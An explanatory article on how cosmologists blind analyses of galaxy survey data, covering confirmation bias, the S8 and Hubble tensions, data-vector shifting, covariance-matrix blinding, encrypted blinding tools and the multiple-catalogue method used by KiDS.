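# Blinding of cosmological parameter analyses in large galaxy surveys

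## What do galaxy surveys measure, and why would a team hide its own answer?

A galaxy survey maps a large area of sky and records the positions, shapes and distances of millions of galaxies. Cosmologists use the maps to measure how much matter the universe contains, how strongly that matter has clumped and how fast space expands. Blinding, or blind analysis, means hiding or altering the result of such a measurement so that the analysts cannot see it while they are still making choices that affect it. They reveal the true result, or "unblind", once they have fixed the analysis and it has passed the tests they agreed on. The practice is now routine in the Dark Energy Survey (DES), the Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS) and the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey (HSC), which photograph the sky through coloured filters, and in the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which spreads the light of each galaxy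 into a spectrum.

### From images to parameters

The raw data of an imaging survey are pixel values. *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments* (Muir, Bernstein and colleagues, 2020) describes how the DES analysis gets from pixels to cosmological parameters. Software turns the pixels into a catalogue of galaxies with their brightnesses and shapes. The team then condenses the catalogue into summary statistics and fits a model to those statistics to estimate the parameters.

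The catalogue records distances as redshifts. The expansion of the universe stretches light as it travels, and this stretching, or redshift, increases with a galaxy's distance. DES, KiDS and HSC estimate redshift from a galaxy's colours, which is quick but imprecise, while DESI measures it from lines in the spectrum. Shapes matter because the gravity of foreground matter bends the light of the galaxies behind it. The resulting distortion, called cosmic shear, is slight and correlated between neighbouring galaxies. Teams can't measure it from a single galaxy because they don't know the galaxy's undistorted shape, so they average over enormous numbers of pairs. They compare the shapes of all pairs at each angular separation, and the resulting curve is a two-point correlation function.

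In its first-year analysis, the DES team combined three such functions, which correlate shear with shear, galaxy positions with shear, and positions with positions. Cosmologists call this combination 3×2pt. The data vector is the list of all the measured points, at every angle and for every redshift slice.

Theory supplies a predicted data vector for any choice of parameters. Some of these are cosmological. Others are nuisance parameters, such as an error in the calibration of the shapes, which the team has to fit or constrain although nobody wants to know them for their own sake. To judge how well prediction and measurement agree, the team also needs a covariance matrix C, a table of how large the random error on each point is and how far the errors on different points go together. With d for the measured data vector and t(Θ) for the prediction at parameters Θ, the mismatch is

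χ² = [d − t(Θ)]ᵀ C⁻¹ [d − t(Θ)].

For Gaussian errors, the likelihood (the probability of the data given the parameters) is proportional to exp(−χ²/2). The team multiplies the likelihood by a prior, which describes what the team assumes about the parameters before seeing the data. This gives the posterior, which describes the parameter values that remain credible given the data. The published value and its error bar summarise the posterior.

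### S8, H0, w and the tensions

Two parameters govern the strength of the lensing signal. Ωm is the share of the universe's energy density that is matter. σ8 describes how unevenly the matter lies: it is the typical size of the density fluctuations between spheres with a radius of 8 Mpc/h, where a megaparsec (Mpc) is about 3.26 million light years and h is the Hubble constant divided by 100. A universe with more matter and a universe with clumpier matter distort galaxy images to much the same degree, so lensing constrains neither number well alone. It does constrain a combination of them,

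S8 = σ8 √(Ωm/0.3).

The square root in the definition of S_8 is a convention. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos (2026) report in *Status of the S_8 Tension* that the best exponent ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the observable and the redshifts of the galaxies.

The Hubble constant H0 is the present expansion rate, in kilometres per second per megaparsec. The parameter w is the ratio of pressure to density of dark energy, the unknown component that makes the expansion accelerate. Both appear in the expansion rate of a spatially flat universe at redshift z, which Brieden, Gil-Marín and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Observers of the Sky*, write as

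H(z) = H0 √[Ωm(1 + z)³ + (1 − Ωm)(1 + z)³⁽¹⁺ʷ⁾].

If w = −1, the second term doesn't depend on z, so dark energy has a constant density. ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, assumes this, and in it the rest of the universe is mostly cold dark matter. Cosmologists use the same formula to convert redshifts into distances, so they have to assume values for these parameters before they can turn a DESI catalogue into a three-dimensional map.

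ΛCDM also predicts today's S8 and H0 when it is fitted to the pattern of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), relic light from some 380,000 years after the Big Bang. A tension is a disagreement between two measurements, usually quoted as the difference between their values divided by √(σA² + σB²), where σA and σB are their error bars. The S8 tension arose when the Planck satellite's 2015 data gave 0.851 ± 0.024 while lensing surveys found about 0.75 to 0.78. Later surveys up to 2024 also came out low, by roughly 1.6σ to 3σ, and the newest results differ on whether a gap remains. The Hubble tension is larger. Measurements in the nearby universe give a faster expansion than the CMB predicts, and *A Chi-Squared Analysis of the Measurements of Two Cosmological Parameters Over Time* (Faerber and López-Corredoira, 2020) cites a difference of 4.4σ. Either tension could point to new physics or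 to an undiscovered error, and every analyst who starts work on a new survey knows in advance which results would favor each explanation.

### How an honest team drifts

To get from images to cosmological parameters, a team makes many choices that have no single right answer. It decides which galaxies are bright and clear enough to keep, and which angular scales to include in the data vector. Small separations carry a lot of signal, but predictions there are unreliable because of the gas that galaxies blow out and the complicated late stages of gravitational collapse. The team also needs a model of intrinsic alignments, the tendency of galaxies that formed in the same surroundings to point the same way, which mimics shear. It must also choose priors for all the nuisance parameters.

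Modest changes to these choices can noticeably shift the result. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos give a rule of thumb for shape calibration that a fractional error in the shear produces about the same fractional error in S8. A 1% error therefore shifts S8 by about 0.008, more than half the ±0.013 uncertainty on the value from Planck's final 2018 release. An error of 0.01 in the mean redshift of one slice of galaxies adds a shift of about 0.003. Changes to the covariance matrix can have as large an effect. In *A blinding solution for inference from astronomical data*, Sellentin (2019) moved the best fit of a KiDS shear analysis by 1.5 standard deviations by altering only the matrix, not the data.

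Brieden and colleagues consider the choice of when to stop looking for errors the most open to confirmation bias. Suppose that a flawless analysis of some data set would give S8 = 0.78, but the code contains two mistakes, one that raises the answer by 0.02 and one that lowers it by 0.02. The first result is therefore 0.78. The team expected something nearer 0.83, so it suspects the result is too low and looks for mistakes that might have lowered it. It finds the second mistake and corrects it. The result is now 0.80, close enough to the expected value given the error bar, so the team publishes it. The correction was valid, but the mistake that raises the answer is still in the code, so the published value is less accurate than the first result.

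Muir and colleagues describe two distributions that analysts bring to a fit. The prior is written down and enters the calculation. The other, which the paper labels "prejudice", is the analysts' private sense of where the answer ought to lie. A previous experiment's result can affect the analysis through either one. A team that accepts Planck's result may use it as a prior. A team that wants to test ΛCDM against Planck has to leave it out of the prior and take care that it does not influence the choice of cuts.

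*Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) shows with a simple calculation that tuning cuts can produce a false signal. In the example, a search for a new particle has 2,500 events in the region of interest, all of them background, and the analysts apply ten successive cuts that should each keep 90 per cent. About 870 events should survive, give or take 30. If the analysts watch the count while they set the thresholds, and each cut keeps on average 1 per cent more than it should, the surplus compounds to about 90 events, which is a 3σ signal. Klein and Roodman add that a bias of 1 per cent per cut is not easy to reach without either hard tuning or a lucky fluctuation at the start.

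### Has expectation shaped published values?

Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, looked for signs of this in the literature. They searched the abstracts of five journals from 1990 to 2010 and collected 637 measurements of 12 parameters. For most of the parameters, they took as the truth the values from seven years of data from WMAP, the CMB satellite that preceded Planck. They then computed each measurement's distance from the "true" value in units of its own error bar.

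They mostly found too much disagreement rather than suspiciously close agreement. Before 2000 the average distance was close to 2, so error bars were too small by about half. Over the whole period, 19 per cent of measurements were off by more than 2σ, compared with the 5 per cent expected from Gaussian errors. The average later fell to about 1. Dark energy was the exception. Of 28 measurements of its density, ΩΛ, published since 2003, only two lay more than 1σ from the WMAP value, whereas about nine should have if the error bars were sound. If the 28 measurements were also independent, two or fewer would lie that far away only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

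The 28 values were not independent, as Croft and Dailey acknowledge. They came from about 11 groups, some of which shared data. Many later papers probably used WMAP results as priors, which pulls an answer towards WMAP even if the researchers are unbiased. Cautious teams may also have made their error bars too wide. Recent values of σ8 and H0 were not as close to WMAP's, although the desire to agree with WMAP should have been just as strong. Croft and Dailey also assume that accurate errors give an average distance of 1, but for Gaussian errors the average is √(2/π), or about 0.8. This makes their supernova results somewhat less odd. With the quoted systematic errors left out, those results averaged 0.50 ± 0.07 and 0.77 ± 0.12 in the two most recent periods, and the second figure is about what accurate error bars should give. The count of two in 28 does not depend on the expected average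 and remains strange.

Published distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud are a clearer example, and a more disputed one. The distance to this small neighbouring galaxy is used to calibrate measurements of H0. Until 2001, the published values scattered far more widely than their error bars allowed. That year a Hubble Space Telescope project adopted a distance modulus (a logarithmic measure of distance) of 18.50 ± 0.10 magnitudes, and the excess scatter disappeared. In *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, Schaefer (2007) examined 31 papers published after 2002. He found that 68 per cent of their values fell within half an error bar of 18.50, against an expected 38 per cent, and the probability of such tight clustering was 0.0023 in a statistical test. Shared inputs could also make papers agree, so he checked the 13 that used Cepheids, a class of pulsating stars,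 and found little overlap between them.

de Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014), in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, came to the opposite view with a larger collection, 233 distances from 1990 to 2013. They judged strong publication bias unlikely as the main cause and blamed shared star samples, calibrations and methods. They also objected that Schaefer's test assumes independent values with a Gaussian spread, and that most of the quoted errors covered only statistical uncertainty. The last objection cuts both ways, since error bars that omit part of the uncertainty should make values scatter too much, and these scattered too little. The larger sample and the account of shared inputs make theirs the better explanation of most of the clustering, but they do not show that expectation played no part. They themselves call the split before 2002 between a "short" and a "long" distance a typical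 example of publication bias.

For the Hubble constant itself, Faerber and López-Corredoira found the reverse pattern. The 163 values they tested, published between 1976 and 2019, were far too scattered for their error bars, at least a fifth of which must have been too small. This is evidence against a field-wide bias towards a single number, but it does not rule out bias within groups. Croft and Dailey recall that for some twenty years the field was divided into one camp near 50 and another near 100, with error bars that did not overlap. Two groups that each confirm their own value will produce this kind of excess scatter.

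Particle physics has a similar record. Klein and Roodman compared past measurements of four quantities, including the neutron lifetime, with the average accepted at the time and with the modern value. The measurements agreed much better with the old averages (χ² of 131, against 250 for the modern values, for about 83 measurements). Klein and Roodman call their sample selective and note that flaws in shared techniques would produce the same pattern.

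The evidence for experimenter's bias is circumstantial, and for cosmology it is weak. In a few places results agree too closely, but this could be because a team stopped checking too early or because it borrowed a prior. The stronger argument for blinding is that analysts can estimate most sources of error and add them to the error bar, but as Klein and Roodman point out, nobody can estimate the size of an experimenter's bias, so teams have to prevent it instead.

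### Where blind analysis came from

Physicists took such precautions long before they had a name for them. In 1932 Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to build a crucial angle in the apparatus close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. He could not compute the ratio without the exact angle, which he avoided learning until the rest of the work was complete.

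Klein and Roodman date modern blinding to around 1990 and the experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which searched for a very rare decay of a particle called the kaon. The physicists knew what energy and momentum the decay products would have. They hid that region of the data, called the "signal box", tuned their selection cuts using the events outside it, and only then opened the box, which was empty. A later kaon experiment, KTeV, used a different method to blind a precision measurement. Its fitting program added a secret constant to the result. At first the program could also flip the sign, so the analysts could not tell whether a correction had moved the result up or down.

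Conley, Goldhaber and colleagues brought the secret constant to cosmology in 2006, in *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae*. These supernovae are exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness, so astronomers can use them to measure distance. In 1998, two groups had used them to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The 2006 team wanted to check that discovery with a new way of analysing the supernovae's brightness. Its members belonged to one of the two groups, so they knew which result would be welcome. They also had to set eight kinds of cut, including cuts on data quality, colour and redshift, which left only about half of their 131 supernovae. They varied the cuts systematically to measure their effect, and saw that doing so gave them room for unconscious fine-tuning. They therefore hid the values of Ωm and ΩΛ by adding unknown offsets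 until they had settled the cuts and the fitting procedure. The unblinded result agreed with an accelerating universe.

Saul Perlmutter, a member of that team and later a Nobel laureate, argued for blind analysis across science in a 2015 *Nature* essay with the social psychologist Robert MacCoun. In an interview with Stanford News (2015), MacCoun distinguished it from double-blind medical trials, which keep patients and doctors from knowing who receives the drug. In a blind analysis, the people who process the data cannot see the outcome. They may keep working after they lift the blind, but they must report any such work as "post-blind", and readers should trust it less. MacCoun did not want to make the method compulsory, and he thought researchers should test its benefits and drawbacks as they would test any treatment.

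The most serious objection to blinding is that researchers who cannot see the answer may miss a discovery. Klein and Roodman repeat a physicist's story about a search for a rare pion decay. The team put all its effort into suppressing background because results from an earlier experiment implied that the signal must be tiny. The signal was a hundred times larger and had been visible since the first day. Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible or leaving part of the data open. MacCoun replied that Perlmutter's researchers had found that blinding made them more creative, but this is testimony from enthusiasts rather than a measurement.

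### Why a survey cannot just cover the signal

E791 could hide its signal because the signal was confined to one region of the data. Sellentin contrasts this with the KiDS shear data, which are smooth curves of correlation against angle with no bump to mark the value of σ8. The parameters can be found only by fitting all the points together. When she plotted the original analysis beside one with a falsified covariance matrix, the two were extremely hard to tell apart by eye. Muir and colleagues conclude that there is no "control" region on which a team could run all its checks while the signal stays hidden, because the points that carry the answer are the same points that need checking.

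Another technique from physics is to add false signals to the data, as the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory did to test its analysts. This works poorly for galaxy surveys because, as Sellentin observes, astronomers remember their images and would soon notice an object that does not belong.

KTeV's secret constant is easier to apply to cosmology. *Cosmological Parameters from Observations of Galaxy Clusters* (2011) recommended it, and the DES team likewise hid the final parameter values in its first-year analysis of clustering and lensing. But Muir and colleagues think this gives weak protection, because one forgotten line of code exposes the true values, and a plot of a theoretical curve over the measured correlations may do the same. Blinding the correlations themselves, at an earlier stage, would be safer, but the three correlation functions in a 3×2pt analysis all depend on the same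 universe. If a team alters only one, the three become inconsistent in a way that no set of parameters can explain, and the team can no longer tell the blinding from a fault in the data.

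## How can the data be shifted without spoiling the checks?

### Hidden axes and shifted values

The simplest blind hides only the final parameter values. In the first-year DES analysis, the team removed the numbers from its plot axes or added an unknown offset to the parameters, according to Muir's (2020) seminar slides, *Blinding multi-probe cosmological experiments*. Analysts could see the shape and width of the posterior but not its position.

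DES teams still use this blind. For *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025), a study of shear correlations among pairs and triples of galaxies, the analysts plotted posteriors without parameter values and looked only at how far apart the posteriors from different data sets lay. They also worked from a catalogue with altered galaxy shapes. A study of galaxy clusters, also titled *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025), hid only the parameters, because DES had already unblinded its 3×2pt analysis. The team shifted each cosmological parameter by a random amount of up to 5σ, and each of seven parameters describing the clusters and galaxies by up to 2σ. The analysts could still see the value of χ² and plot the true data with the best-fitting curve.

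Besides the risk of accidental unblinding, Muir and colleagues see a temptation to peek when the blinding is so "thin". Analysts also learn from experience how the correlation functions respond to σ8, so they may recognize from the data alone whether a change to the analysis raises or lowers the result. The unblinded plots in the cluster study still allow this.

### What a better blind has to do

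Muir and colleagues require a blinding method to conceal the result, preserve the team's ability to find errors, and be feasible.

To conceal the result, blinding must be able to shift it into or out of the range the analysts expect. A team hoping to confirm w = −1 should believe that a blinded value of −1.2 could come from a true value of −1, and that a blinded −1 could come from a true −1.2. Muir and colleagues set no strict numerical standard, since nobody can measure prejudice exactly, but they suggest that shifts in w should be able to reach four or five times the expected error bar.

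Many error checks are null tests, which measure a quantity that should be zero if the data are sound. For instance, once a team has corrected for dust, the positions of distant galaxies should not correlate with the positions of stars in the Milky Way. A null test on the blinded data must give zero, within the noise, if and only if the same test on the true data would. Blinding must also preserve the quality of the overall fit, because raising the best-fit χ² would make sound data look faulty and lowering it could hide a real fault.

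Whether a shift is feasible depends mostly on the stage at which a team makes it. A team can't usefully alter the pixels unless it replaces the whole survey with a simulation. It can alter the catalogue if changing one parameter corresponds to changing one property of the galaxies. In its first-year shear analysis, DES multiplied all galaxy ellipticities by a secret factor, which has nearly the same effect as rescaling σ8. But Muir and colleagues could not find any change to the catalogue that kept lensing and clustering consistent with each other, so they chose to alter the data vector.

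### Every check assumes a model

A blind can preserve only the checks that the team has defined, and each check assumes some class of models. Suppose a team fits ΛCDM separately to nearby and distant supernovae and gets two different answers. The data contain an error if ΛCDM is true, but may be fine if it isn't. Muir and colleagues point out that dark energy was discovered through this kind of mismatch, when supernova data failed to fit a universe without it.

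Even a test that looks purely technical can depend on theory. Gravitational lensing produces almost no B modes, which are swirling patterns in galaxy shapes, so analysts treat them as a sign of a problem with the data. But B modes can also arise from intrinsic alignments or under modified theories of gravity. The only comparison that needs no model is between two measurements of exactly the same quantity. A team therefore has to decide before it blinds the data which disagreements would count as errors and which as discoveries.

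### Adding the difference between two predictions

The method of Muir and colleagues reuses the software that the team already needs for its fits. The team chooses reference parameters Θref near the middle of the plausible range, and a program draws a secret shift ΔΘ. The program predicts the data vector with and without the shift, and adds the difference to the measured data vector d:

d_blind = d + t(Θref + ΔΘ) − t(Θref).

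The analysts run all their tests on d_blind. When the tests pass, they repeat the fit with d.

To see why the checks survive, write the measurement as d = t(Θtrue) + n + s, where n is random noise and s is an undiscovered fault in the data. If the prediction t depends linearly on the parameters, a given shift changes it by the same amount wherever one starts, so

d_blind = t(Θtrue + ΔΘ) + n + s.

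The shifted data are what the survey would have recorded, with the same noise and the same fault, in a universe whose parameters differ from ours by ΔΘ. The best-fitting parameters move by ΔΘ and χ² stays the same, so the fault is as visible as before. The three correlation functions of a 3×2pt analysis remain consistent because their shifts are all calculated from the same set of parameters. Muir and colleagues also considered multiplying the data by the ratio of the two predictions. That would rescale the noise along with the signal and behave unpredictably wherever the predicted signal is close to zero.

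Real predictions are not linear in the parameters, so the blinded data can imply a different shift from the one intended. As a toy example, let the data vector be a single noiseless number equal to σ8², which is roughly how a shear correlation depends on σ8. Suppose the reference is σ8 = 0.80, the secret shift is +0.05 and the true value is 0.76. The measured value is then 0.76² = 0.5776. The predictions at the shifted and reference values differ by 0.85² − 0.80² = 0.7225 − 0.6400 = 0.0825. Adding this difference to the measured value gives a blinded value of 0.6601, which an analyst would read as σ8 = 0.8125, whereas a perfect shift would give 0.81.

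The extra 0.0025 arises because the program calculated the effect of the shift at 0.80, where σ8² climbs more steeply than at 0.76. This is harmless for a single measurement, since the blinded answer doesn't need to take a particular value. But a second measurement, proportional to σ8 rather than σ8², would give a blinded value of exactly 0.81, so the two would disagree even though the true data agreed perfectly. Nobody would notice the disagreement if each measurement determined σ8 to within 0.03, but if each determined it to within 0.0005, the team would start looking for a fault that does not exist.

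In the toy, the blinded number exceeds 0.81² by 0.0040, which is twice the product of the shift (0.05) and the distance between the truth and the reference (0.04). Muir and colleagues derive the general rule by expanding the prediction to second order in the parameters. The distortion of the data is proportional to the product of the shift and the distance, and χ² depends on the square of the distortion. The added misfit therefore scales as

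Δχ² ~ |ΔΘ|² |Θtrue − Θref|² / σ²,

where σ stands for the survey's measurement error on the parameters. The misfit vanishes if the reference happens to be the truth, and doubling both the shift and the distance makes it 16 times larger.

Muir and colleagues expect blinding to become easier as surveys improve. If a new survey halves the errors, and the shift and the distance can also be halved, Δχ² falls to a quarter. They add an exception for cases where earlier experiments disagree by much more than the new error bar, because the shift must then stay large enough to span the disagreement. The S8 dispute fits this exception rather well. If neither the shift nor the distance shrank, halving the errors would quadruple Δχ².

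### The test on simulated DES data

Before DES relied on the method for its Year 3 analysis, Muir and colleagues tried it on simulated data. Each data vector had 457 points, and the model had 27 free parameters, including w. They used the Year 1 software and scaled the covariance matrix to 27 per cent to reflect the larger area of sky. They generated 100 realisations, each with its own true parameters and secret shift. The shifts ranged up to 0.12 in σ8, about three times the expected error bar, and up to 0.5 in w. The simulated data contained no noise, so the unblinded fit was perfect and any misfit after blinding came from the blinding or from an imperfect search for the best fit.

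They set the limit at Δχ² = 30. With 457 points and 27 parameters, noise alone makes χ² fluctuate by √(2 × 430), or about 29, so a smaller increase in χ² should not decide whether a team accepts its data. None of the 100 realisations exceeded the limit. One had shifts of Δσ8 = −0.117, which is close to the maximum, and Δw = +0.314, but its Δχ² was only 1.86. The posterior moved about as far as the input shift implied. Repeating the test with noise in the data led to the same conclusion.

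Whether a χ² increase of 30 is a safe limit depends on the test a team applies. The DES Year 1 team required χ² per degree of freedom to be below 1.4, and an extra 30 changes that ratio by only 0.07. Some teams instead require a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least this bad) above 0.01. With 430 degrees of freedom, an extra 30 would lower a p-value of 0.08 to that limit. The simulated DES values stayed well below 30, so the problem mainly concerns other teams that adopt the same limit.

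χ² is also not the only thing that analysts check. In two realisations where the truth lay far from the reference, the blinding pushed the posterior for some of the galaxy bias parameters against the edge of the allowed range. Galaxy bias describes how much more strongly galaxies cluster than matter does. Analysts normally read such a collision as a sign that something is wrong, so here the blind could set off a false alarm. Muir and colleagues suggest that one designated member could look at how the posterior behaves under a different secret shift.

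A harsher test also drew the nuisance parameters from wide ranges, up to three standard deviations of their priors or, for galaxy bias, the full range allowed. Four of the 100 realisations then exceeded 30. In all four, the shift was large and the true universe was extremely far from the reference, equivalent to about 50σ given the expected errors. Muir and colleagues concluded that a sensible choice of reference would rule out such failures in practice. As a safeguard, a team could prepare several blinded data vectors from different references and accept the data if any one of them fits. This would make the test somewhat easier to pass, though they expect that data with real faults would still fail.

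DES later used the method in Year 3, when it also altered the shapes in the catalogue and hid the parameter values, and used the method again in Year 6. *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025), an analysis of 107 million galaxies, applied the shift without altering the catalogue. Its analysts could have unblinded themselves by comparing their correlations with those of DES, but they thought this was unlikely to happen by accident in such a small team.

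The model that generates the shift can be simpler than the one that fits the data. *Not all lensing is low* (2024), which combined DESI galaxies with DES lensing, used a linear galaxy bias model to compute the shift and a more complex one to fit the data. The fit to the blinded data was still good, with a χ² of 27.7 for 54 points.

### Hiding the answer in the covariance matrix

The main alternative is to falsify the covariance matrix, which Sellentin tried on the KiDS data. A fit gives more weight to points with smaller errors, so changing the errors changes the answer. Suppose two independent measurements give S8 = 0.76 and 0.80. With equal errors, the best estimate is 0.78. If a false matrix gives the second measurement three times the weight of the first, the best estimate becomes 0.79.

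The person who prepares the blind, the "blinder", chooses a starting point Θo close to the probable best fit and a target Θt. An algorithm then alters the matrix so that

χ²(Θt, false matrix) = χ²(Θo, true matrix).

The target now fits as well as the starting point did before. A huge number of false matrices satisfy this one condition, because the matrix for the 130 points of the KiDS shear data has more than 8,000 independent entries. The algorithm makes random changes so that the tampering is hard to reverse. It keeps the determinant constant so that the posterior does not grow or shrink, and it can hold other features close to their original values. In the KiDS demonstration, moving S8 into agreement with Planck did not require changing any entry by more than about 27 per cent.

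Unblinding also takes little computation with this method, since the team can reweight the parameter samples from the blinded fit instead of running a new fit. Muir and colleagues' method requires a new fit, although they argue that the delay may be useful because it makes a busy collaboration stop and consider whether the analysis is ready.

Sellentin also describes an earlier KiDS analysis in which the team had several blinded posteriors to choose from. Many researchers wrongly guessed that the one with the lowest χ² was the true one. She therefore suggests that the blinder should also set χ² to a value of their choice. However, a team cannot use χ² to judge its data if someone has chosen the value in advance.

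Muir and colleagues object on related grounds. The equality above holds for one pair of points. If the true parameters lie elsewhere, the two matrices can give different values of χ² even when the predictions are linear, where their own method is exact. The false matrix also depends on the measured data, so they doubt that every validation test would give the same result as before. They call for numerical tests across the full range of parameters.

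An early use on real data did not provide them. Vakili and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of red-sequence galaxies in the fourth data release of the Kilo-Degree Survey*, measured galaxy bias while blinding the covariance matrix with Sellentin's method. They placed the starting point and the target only 0.02 apart, at 1.80 and 1.78 for one of their two samples. The error bars on their results ranged from 0.06 to 0.18, so the shift was at most a third of an error bar and concealed very little. They also did not constrain the width of the posterior. They acknowledge that this had odd-looking effects but considered the blind good enough for its purpose. Their analysis shows that the method can be run on real data, but it does not answer the objection.

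*KiDS-1000 Cosmology* (2020) predicted that future KiDS analyses would probably adopt Sellentin's approach, but the main shear analysis that followed, *KiDS-Legacy* (2025), still used altered catalogues. In *Smokescreen*, Loureiro, Muir and colleagues (2026) describe covariance blinding as elegant but hard to apply, because some teams calculate the covariance matrix from theory while others estimate it from simulations or by resampling the data. Muir helped develop the rival method, so this assessment is not neutral, but a recent DESI analysis gives it some support.

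### Refitting the galaxies in DESI's 3×2pt analysis

Porredon, Blake and colleagues (2025), in *DESI-DR1 3 × 2-PT ANALYSIS*, combined the positions of DESI galaxies with the shapes of galaxies from DES, KiDS and HSC. They used Muir and colleagues' formula with one change. In the original version, the nuisance parameters have the same values in both predictions. Porredon and colleagues instead refitted the galaxy bias to the data for each of the two sets of cosmological parameters:

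d_blind = d + t(Θref + ΔΘ, b′) − t(Θref, b),

where b and b′ are the biases that bring each prediction as close as possible to the measured data.

Galaxy clustering scales roughly as (bσ8)². If σ8 rises from 0.80 to 0.85 while the bias stays the same, the predicted clustering rises by 13 per cent. If the program can lower the bias from 2.00 to 1.88, the predicted clustering hardly changes, and the shift appears mainly in the lensing correlations. The data vector therefore changes less, which can introduce less nonlinear distortion.

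Porredon and colleagues support this with an inequality. Both predictions lie near the measured data, so they cannot lie far from each other:

‖shift‖² ≤ 2‖first prediction − d‖² + 2‖second prediction − d‖².

The distances here are in units of χ². This guarantee is loose, because noise alone makes each distance on the right roughly equal to the number of data points, which is 364 for the combination with DES. Tests on mock data provide better evidence, since the method moved the parameters as intended without significantly changing χ². The refit makes the shift depend on the measured data, which is one reason Muir and colleagues dislike covariance blinding. But the program still adds a difference between two predictions of the same model, so it creates no misfit as long as the predictions are close to linear.

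The secret shifts ranged up to 0.05 in Ωm and 0.12 in σ8, in either direction. Together they could move S8 from its reference value of 0.83 to anywhere between about 0.65 and 1.03, a range much wider than the final error bars of 0.02 to 0.03. The concealment was weaker for the shear correlations because the three lensing surveys had already published them, so anyone could have worked out the shift by comparing the blinded curves with the published ones.

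The team soon had to test whether the checks still worked on blinded data. It required a p-value above 0.01 for every combination of data, but most of the first blinded fits had low p-values. The team compared its covariance matrices with those of the lensing surveys and found that it had to account for the exact number of galaxy pairs. Fits that included galaxy clustering were still poor. The calculated matrix for clustering ignored the effects of the survey's edges, so the team replaced it with one estimated from the data by leaving out one patch of sky at a time. After that, only some combinations with an older HSC data set gave low p-values, and the team moved those results to an appendix.

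The fitted parameters barely changed, but the episode is a good reason to shift the data vector rather than blind the covariance matrix. The faults were in the covariance matrix, and the analysts found them by comparing their unblinded matrix with other unblinded matrices. If they had blinded the matrix, they could hardly have made that comparison without unblinding the analysis.

### Locking the true data away

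Muir and colleagues do not claim that their method is secure. Anyone with the blinding code can recover the secret shift by running the code on a data vector of zeros. In DES Year 3, the script that measured the correlations also applied the shift automatically, using a text string to seed the random draw. This prevents accidental unblinding, but still relies on analysts not to recover the shift deliberately.

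The same is true of TXPipe, a software pipeline for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's ten-year imaging survey. TXPipe includes a version of Muir and colleagues' shift that reads its seed from the settings file. It can replace the true data with an empty file, but this option is off by default. The default spread of the shifts in σ8 is 0.01, several times smaller than the gap between Planck and the early lensing results, so a team that wanted to hide which of the two its result was closer to would have to increase the spread.

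Loureiro and colleagues wrote Smokescreen, an open-source program, as a standard tool for the Rubin analyses. It computes the shift with the same theoretical model the team will use for its fits and writes a blinded file. It then encrypts the original data and, by default, deletes the unencrypted version. It saves the key in a separate file, so a blinding committee can hold it until the team has frozen its analysis.

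Encryption blocks the easiest ways to see the true data by mistake, but it does not stop a determined analyst. For auditing, Smokescreen records the seed, the time and the user's name in the blinded file, and Loureiro and colleagues state that this is enough to reconstruct the blinding configuration. Anyone who does so can recompute the shift and subtract it. An analyst who still has the true catalogue can also measure the correlations again, which is a reason to alter the catalogue as well, as DES does.

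The published test of Smokescreen is modest. Loureiro and colleagues simulated a first-year Rubin 3×2pt data vector with 415 points and made two blinded versions. One raised the amplitude of the primordial fluctuations, which determines σ8, by about 5 per cent and moved w to −1.1. The other lowered the amplitude by about the same amount and moved w to −0.9. When they fitted the blinded data, they got w = −1.09 and w = −0.90, and χ² rose by less than 2 in both cases. But they varied only three parameters, and the simulated universe had the same amplitude and w as the reference. Under Muir and colleagues' scaling rule, the shift should add no misfit in that case. A harder test, with a simulated universe far from the reference and a full set of nuisance parameters, is planned for a later study. The KiDS collaboration is already using the program for its next combined analysis.

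Another KiDS team used encryption to make its blinding more secure. For *KiDS-Legacy* (2026), a joint analysis of second- and third-order shear, a person outside the core team created a pair of encryption keys and gave the analysts only the public one, which can encrypt a file but not decrypt it. The software read the true third-order data once and encrypted them immediately. The analysts then worked on several versions of the data, each with a different shift of the kind Muir and colleagues proposed. One shift was zero, so the analysts had the true data throughout, but they could not tell which version was real without the outsider's private key.

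## How do KiDS and HSC hide the real catalogue among altered copies?

KiDS began mixing true data with false versions for its first lensing papers, long before its third-order team added encryption. Kuijken, Heymans and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Gravitational Lensing Analysis of the Kilo Degree Survey*. Analysts who have only altered data must rerun the analysis after lifting the blind, and could then make small adjustments, such as changing the angular scales they include. KiDS therefore gave its analysts the true data from the start, among false versions that looked equally plausible, so the final result already existed when the team learned which version was real.

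### Four columns of galaxy shapes

The KiDS catalogue lists an ellipticity for every galaxy, which is zero for a round image and grows as the image becomes more elongated. Before the team received the catalogue, a program added three false columns of ellipticities and put all four in a secret order. Matthias Bartelmann, a colleague from outside the team, chose the settings and kept the key. The program calculated each column from the true ellipticity ε as

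ε_A = ε exp{k_A [1 − (ε/ε_max)²]²},

where ε_max is the largest ellipticity in the catalogue and k_A is a constant for column A. The true column has k = 0. If k = 0.2, the program raises the ellipticity of a nearly round galaxy by 22 per cent and that of a galaxy halfway to the maximum by 12 per cent, and leaves the most elongated galaxies as they were. Multiplying every ellipticity by the same number would have moved the upper limit, and anyone who plotted the distribution could have picked out the false columns.

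Analysts can divide one column by another to work out how far apart their values of k are. This doesn't tell them which k is zero, although it may narrow the choice. Bartelmann had to keep every k between −0.2 and 0.2, so an analyst who knew this limit could rule out any column whose k differed from another's by more than 0.2.

The shifts had to be large enough to hide whether KiDS agreed with Planck, but small enough that a false column would not look odd in other checks. The permitted range could move the amplitude of matter clustering by up to about 10 times Planck's error bar. Kuijken and colleagues write that a stronger distortion might have shown up in the distribution of ellipticities, the lensing signal around foreground galaxies, or the way the signal changes with redshift or with the quality of the galaxy images.

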